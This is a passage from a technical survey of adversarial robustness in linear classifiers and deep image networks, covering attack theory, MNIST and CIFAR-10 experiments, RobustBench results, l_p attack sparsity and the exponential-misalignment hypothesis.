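The attack acts mainly as a strong penalty when the errors are large compared with the weights, and mainly as a larger step size once the fit is good. If the ratio of errors to weights converges, w tends to the solution of a ridge regression with the penalty given by the limiting ratio. The attack therefore has almost no effect in directions where the inputs vary a lot, but strongly shrinks the weights in the others.

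Sabelli also shows that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights. In ordinary least squares without noise, every error is zero at the solution, so the updates shrink to zero, and any constant step size below a known limit brings w steadily closer. Under attack, each example has an error of ε||w||₂ even when the clean fit is perfect, so random updates keep moving w. The step size that decreases the distance fastest shrinks to zero near the solution. Calculating it requires knowing that solution, so it can guide the design of schedules but can't be used directly.

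### Inputs that are not Gaussian

All these calculations assume Gaussian inputs, but the results often hold for other inputs too. Gardner originally used patterns with entries of ±1, which give the same capacity as Gaussian patterns. In simulations by Taheri and colleagues, the predictions also held for some other distributions without heavy tails. Vilucchio and colleagues cite universality theorems showing that certain high-dimensional models have the same errors as Gaussian ones.

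But capacity under attack depends on more than the means and correlations of the inputs. If we multiply each of Gardner's random inputs by 0.5 or 1.32, with equal probability, the coordinates still have mean 0 and variance 1 and remain uncorrelated. Without an attack, the capacity remains 2, because rescaling an input never moves it across the boundary. With a Euclidean budget of 1, the short inputs need a margin of 2 before rescaling and the long ones need 0.76. The capacity is then one divided by the average of F(2) and F(0.76), which is 0.31, compared with 0.52 without the rescaling. Photographs vary similarly in contrast, so a Gaussian model with the right correlations could predict ordinary separability well but robust separability badly.

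The l_∞ predictions also assume that the signal is spread over a fixed share of the features. If μ has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, a classifier that uses only this feature has a robust error of 31% against an l_∞ budget of 0.5, in any dimension. Such a classifier can withstand much larger budgets than the 1/√d scaling suggests.

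## Experiments on linear classifiers and on deep networks

For linear classifiers, experiments can measure the robust error exactly. For deep networks, the measured error also depends on how well the attacker searched.

### Handwritten 3s and 7s

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. The classifier mislabeled 1.6% of the clean test images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), in the direction that increased the loss, the error rose to 99%. Since this shift is the optimal l_∞ attack on a linear classifier, 99% is the classifier's exact robust error at ε = 0.25.

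The result supports the claim that small changes to many features add up. The attack lowers the score by 0.25||w||₁, while random changes of ±0.25 typically shift it by about 0.25||w||₂. If all 784 weights have the same size, the attack shifts the score 28 times as far as random changes do.

People can still read the attacked digits easily. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding each one would undo most of the attack, as in the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues. The 99% therefore reflects a weakness of this linear classifier rather than of the task.

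Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression was far from the most robust linear classifier possible. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes a logistic regression with an l_2 penalty on the weights and a different initialization, which had an attacked error of 59% at the same attack budget and a clean error of 4%. An l_1 penalty gave a slightly lower attacked error, as expected, since l_1 is the dual norm of l_∞. Goodfellow and colleagues also derived the closed form of the robust logistic loss, but they reported no attacked error for a logistic regression trained on it.

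### Two discs and the Iris flowers

Charles and colleagues used two small data sets, both under Euclidean attack, to test their results on the speed of adversarial training. For the first, they drew 50 random points from each of two discs of radius 1, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with labels +1 and −1. They added the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to fix the attainable margin at 1. Training started from w = (0, 1), whose boundary cuts through both discs. The second data set consists of two species from Iris, a collection of flower measurements, and has an attainable margin of about 1.22.

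Charles and colleagues ran gradient descent on the logistic loss with budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and repeated the runs with stochastic gradient descent. On both data sets, the margin in each run with a positive budget quickly reached that budget and then grew much more slowly. Ordinary training generally took much longer to reach the same margins. They plotted the margins but gave no step counts. For comparison, the mistake bound limits the adversarial perceptron to at most 18, 49 and 225 updates on the discs for budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

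The theory predicts the slowdown, since the direction of w changes only logarithmically once every attacked score is positive. Larger budgets generally gave a larger margin at any given step, even though the upper bounds on the number of steps get worse as ε approaches γ. These results are compatible because the bounds are on the number of steps needed to reach a margin of ε, which is harder when ε is larger.

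Adversarial training also lowered the clean loss faster than ordinary training did. This is probably because the length of w grows roughly as ln t/(γ − ε), so a larger attack budget ε makes the clean scores grow faster.

These experiments don't test the dependence on dimension, since the data have only two and four features. The range of step sizes also weakens the comparison with ordinary training. Charles and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each budget, but the largest value they tried was 0.1. Ordinary logistic regression on separable data tolerates much larger steps, and might have caught up with adversarial training if it had used them.

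### Why a failed attack proves little

The closed form for the worst attack relies on splitting the score of x + δ into ⟨w,x⟩ + ⟨w,δ⟩. The score g(x + δ) of a deep network doesn't split this way. Close to x, it behaves roughly like a linear score with weight vector ∇g(x), and Hölder's inequality then suggests that an attacker can lower it by about ε||∇g(x)||_q. But the gradient changes as the attacker moves through the ball, so the actual decrease may be larger or smaller.

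Attackers therefore have to search. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in every coordinate, using only the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Finding a misclassified point proves that the network is vulnerable at that input, but a better search might succeed where this one finds nothing, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

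A verifier tries to prove that the network's answer is correct throughout the ball. The proportion of inputs for which it succeeds is the certified accuracy, the main measure in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and similar work. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a proof can fail even when no attack exists.

The guarantees of the earlier sections depend on the same linearity. The perceptron's mistake bound is proved by tracking the inner product of w with a fixed separator, and the convergence results for gradient descent need a loss that is convex in the weights. Neither argument applies to deep networks. An adversarially trained network has no guaranteed margin, even on its training set, unless a verifier can establish one.

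RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an l_∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker can thus change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by about 3% of its range. The leaderboard scores every network with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, and also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. These are some of its entries as of April 2026:

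| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Small network trained for verification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| k-winners-take-all activations | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Neural ODE block added to a robust network | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Top-ranked network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

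A verifier has proved that the small network's robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. The other entries have no proven lower bound.

The network with the neural ODE block lost seven points of accuracy when attacked with images crafted against the network it was built on. MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations inside the network, seemed to raise the top-ranked network's accuracy by 1.6 points. An attack that replaced the operator's gradient with an approximation then brought the accuracy to 0.6 points below that of the original network. Both modifications had mostly made it harder for attacks to find images that the network misclassifies.

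### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Excluding scores that later attacks have reduced, the highest robust accuracy for a deterministic network appears to be 74.97% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Wu, Song and colleagues reached it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by adversarially training a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized network trained without attacked examples. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an attacker of the second network has to average over its randomness, here using 20 random draws.

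Wu and colleagues also provide some evidence on how much data robust training needs. They trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real photographs and images from a generative model, and attacked it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all real | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 90% generated | 94.40% | 73.77% |

The 17-point gain in robust accuracy fits the claim by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning takes more examples. But clean accuracy rose by just as much, so the table alone can't show whether robust learning in particular needs more data or whether data was short in general. The ordinary network on the leaderboard reached 94.78% clean accuracy without extra images. This is some evidence that the real photographs are enough for ordinary training, though the two networks have different architectures.

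### How attacks change with the norm

If one coordinate of a linear classifier has twice the weight of another, the best l_p attack changes it twice as much at p = 2, four times as much at p = 1.5, about ten times as much at p = 1.3 and over a thousand times as much at p = 1.1. Attacks should therefore become steadily sparser as p falls towards 1.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested whether this happens in deep networks. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on four image datasets, with p between 1 and 2. To make the norms comparable, they chose ε for each network, dataset and p so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. They measured sparsity by how unevenly an attack distributes its changes, and smoothness by how little the perturbation changes when blurred or locally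 averaged.

Sparsity fell overall as p rose, but it peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off around p = 1.4. The best compromise between the two was usually at a p from 1.3 to 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly higher for transformers.

The peak partly reflects the search algorithms. Duhme and colleagues used one algorithm at p = 1 and another for larger p, and the results jump between p = 1 and p = 1.01. Their text contradicts itself on which algorithm gives sparser attacks, but the one for larger p usually changes fewer pixels. This algorithm repeatedly solves the linear attack problem with the current gradient in place of w, while keeping each pixel within its valid range. If the gradient is largest at different pixels from one step to the next, the combined attack can change many pixels even when each step changes few. After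 adversarial training, attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single colour value. They tested three attacks on six pairings of an ordinary network with an image dataset, using l_1 budgets of 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for the larger images of ImageNet. In all 18 settings, some cap of at most 32/255 preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success, with a median of 97%. The tightest such caps reduced the largest single change by a median of 80% and spread the attacks over nearly three times as many values.

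The linear theory suggests why caps weaken the attack so little. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, an l_1 budget of B with a cap of c lets the attacker move B/c coordinates by c each. This lowers the score by B times the average of the B/c largest absolute weights, compared with B||w||_∞ without a cap. For B = 4 and c = 16/255, the average covers about 64 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. The cap reduces the attack's effect only slightly if the 64 largest gradient entries are of similar size. But success rates are a coarse measure of this reduction, because an attack with more budget than it needs can lose much of its effect and still cross the boundary.

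The attacker has to take the cap into account during the search. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it searched within a cap of 16/255. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped a finished uncapped attack to the same limit, it succeeded on only 4%, because clipping removes the excess change without adding any elsewhere to compensate.

In one of their experiments, an attack against a transformer on ImageNet succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped attack is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed successful attacks on at least 15% of the images.

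Adversarially trained networks gave less uniform results. On two networks trained against l_∞ attacks, one attack kept 95% of its success only when uncapped, while another could be capped and still keep that much. The uncapped success rates also give some evidence on whether protection carries over between norms. With an l_1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded on 96% of images against an ordinary network, 28.5% against a network trained for l_∞ attacks, and 8.65% against one trained for l_1 attacks. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the linear theory that the defence should match the attacker's norm.

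### Linearity and exponential misalignment

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If so, a single step along the signs of the gradient should fool them. On MNIST, such a step with ε = 0.25 raised the error of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4%. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images reduced the error under attack to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or 90%, depending on the type of noise, as expected if only changes aligned with the gradient do much harm.

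An l_1 penalty on the first layer's weights worked poorly as a substitute for adversarial training. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the attack budget, left the network with over 5% error on its training set. In a deep network, such a penalty greatly overestimates the damage an attacker can do.

The 17.9% is an error rate under a one-step attack, and many-step attacks are generally stronger. The extra steps wouldn't strengthen the attack if networks were close to linear throughout the perturbation ball. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, add that linearity doesn't reliably predict which data sets suffer from adversarial examples or how large a change is needed. They also object that the attacks on 3s and 7s are plainly visible and roughly resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas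 those on large image networks look like fine-grained noise.

A recent alternative is to study all the inputs a network assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class's region as the set of images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, mainly with the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially.

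For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the regions it confidently assigned to a single class had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of a single class had about 10. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person would. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment and propose that it causes adversarial examples, because a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image.

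Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional regions that were farther from random noise. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, samples generated from noise looked recognizably like deer, dogs or horses. The main patterns also appeared on ImageNet.

The correlation is weaker evidence for the proposed cause than it appears, because the measured dimension partly depends on how easily the network can be pushed into a class, which is the fragility that the dimension is supposed to explain. Sampling starts from random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the samples are still almost pure noise and their measured dimension is close to the maximum.

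Salvatore and colleagues also calculate the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid that represents a class region. The squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum. In this model, the remaining distance of about 7 is still too large for an l_∞ attack of size 8/255, which can move a point a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74.

A high-dimensional region of confident predictions does not by itself make a classifier fragile. The inputs that a linear classifier confidently labels positive form a half-space, which has the full dimension d whatever the classifier's margin on the data. Yet if the data are robustly separable, a linear classifier can withstand every attack within the budget. Robust networks may still need lower-dimensional regions on photographs, where the classes are not linearly separable, but the reason would have to be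 specific to images.
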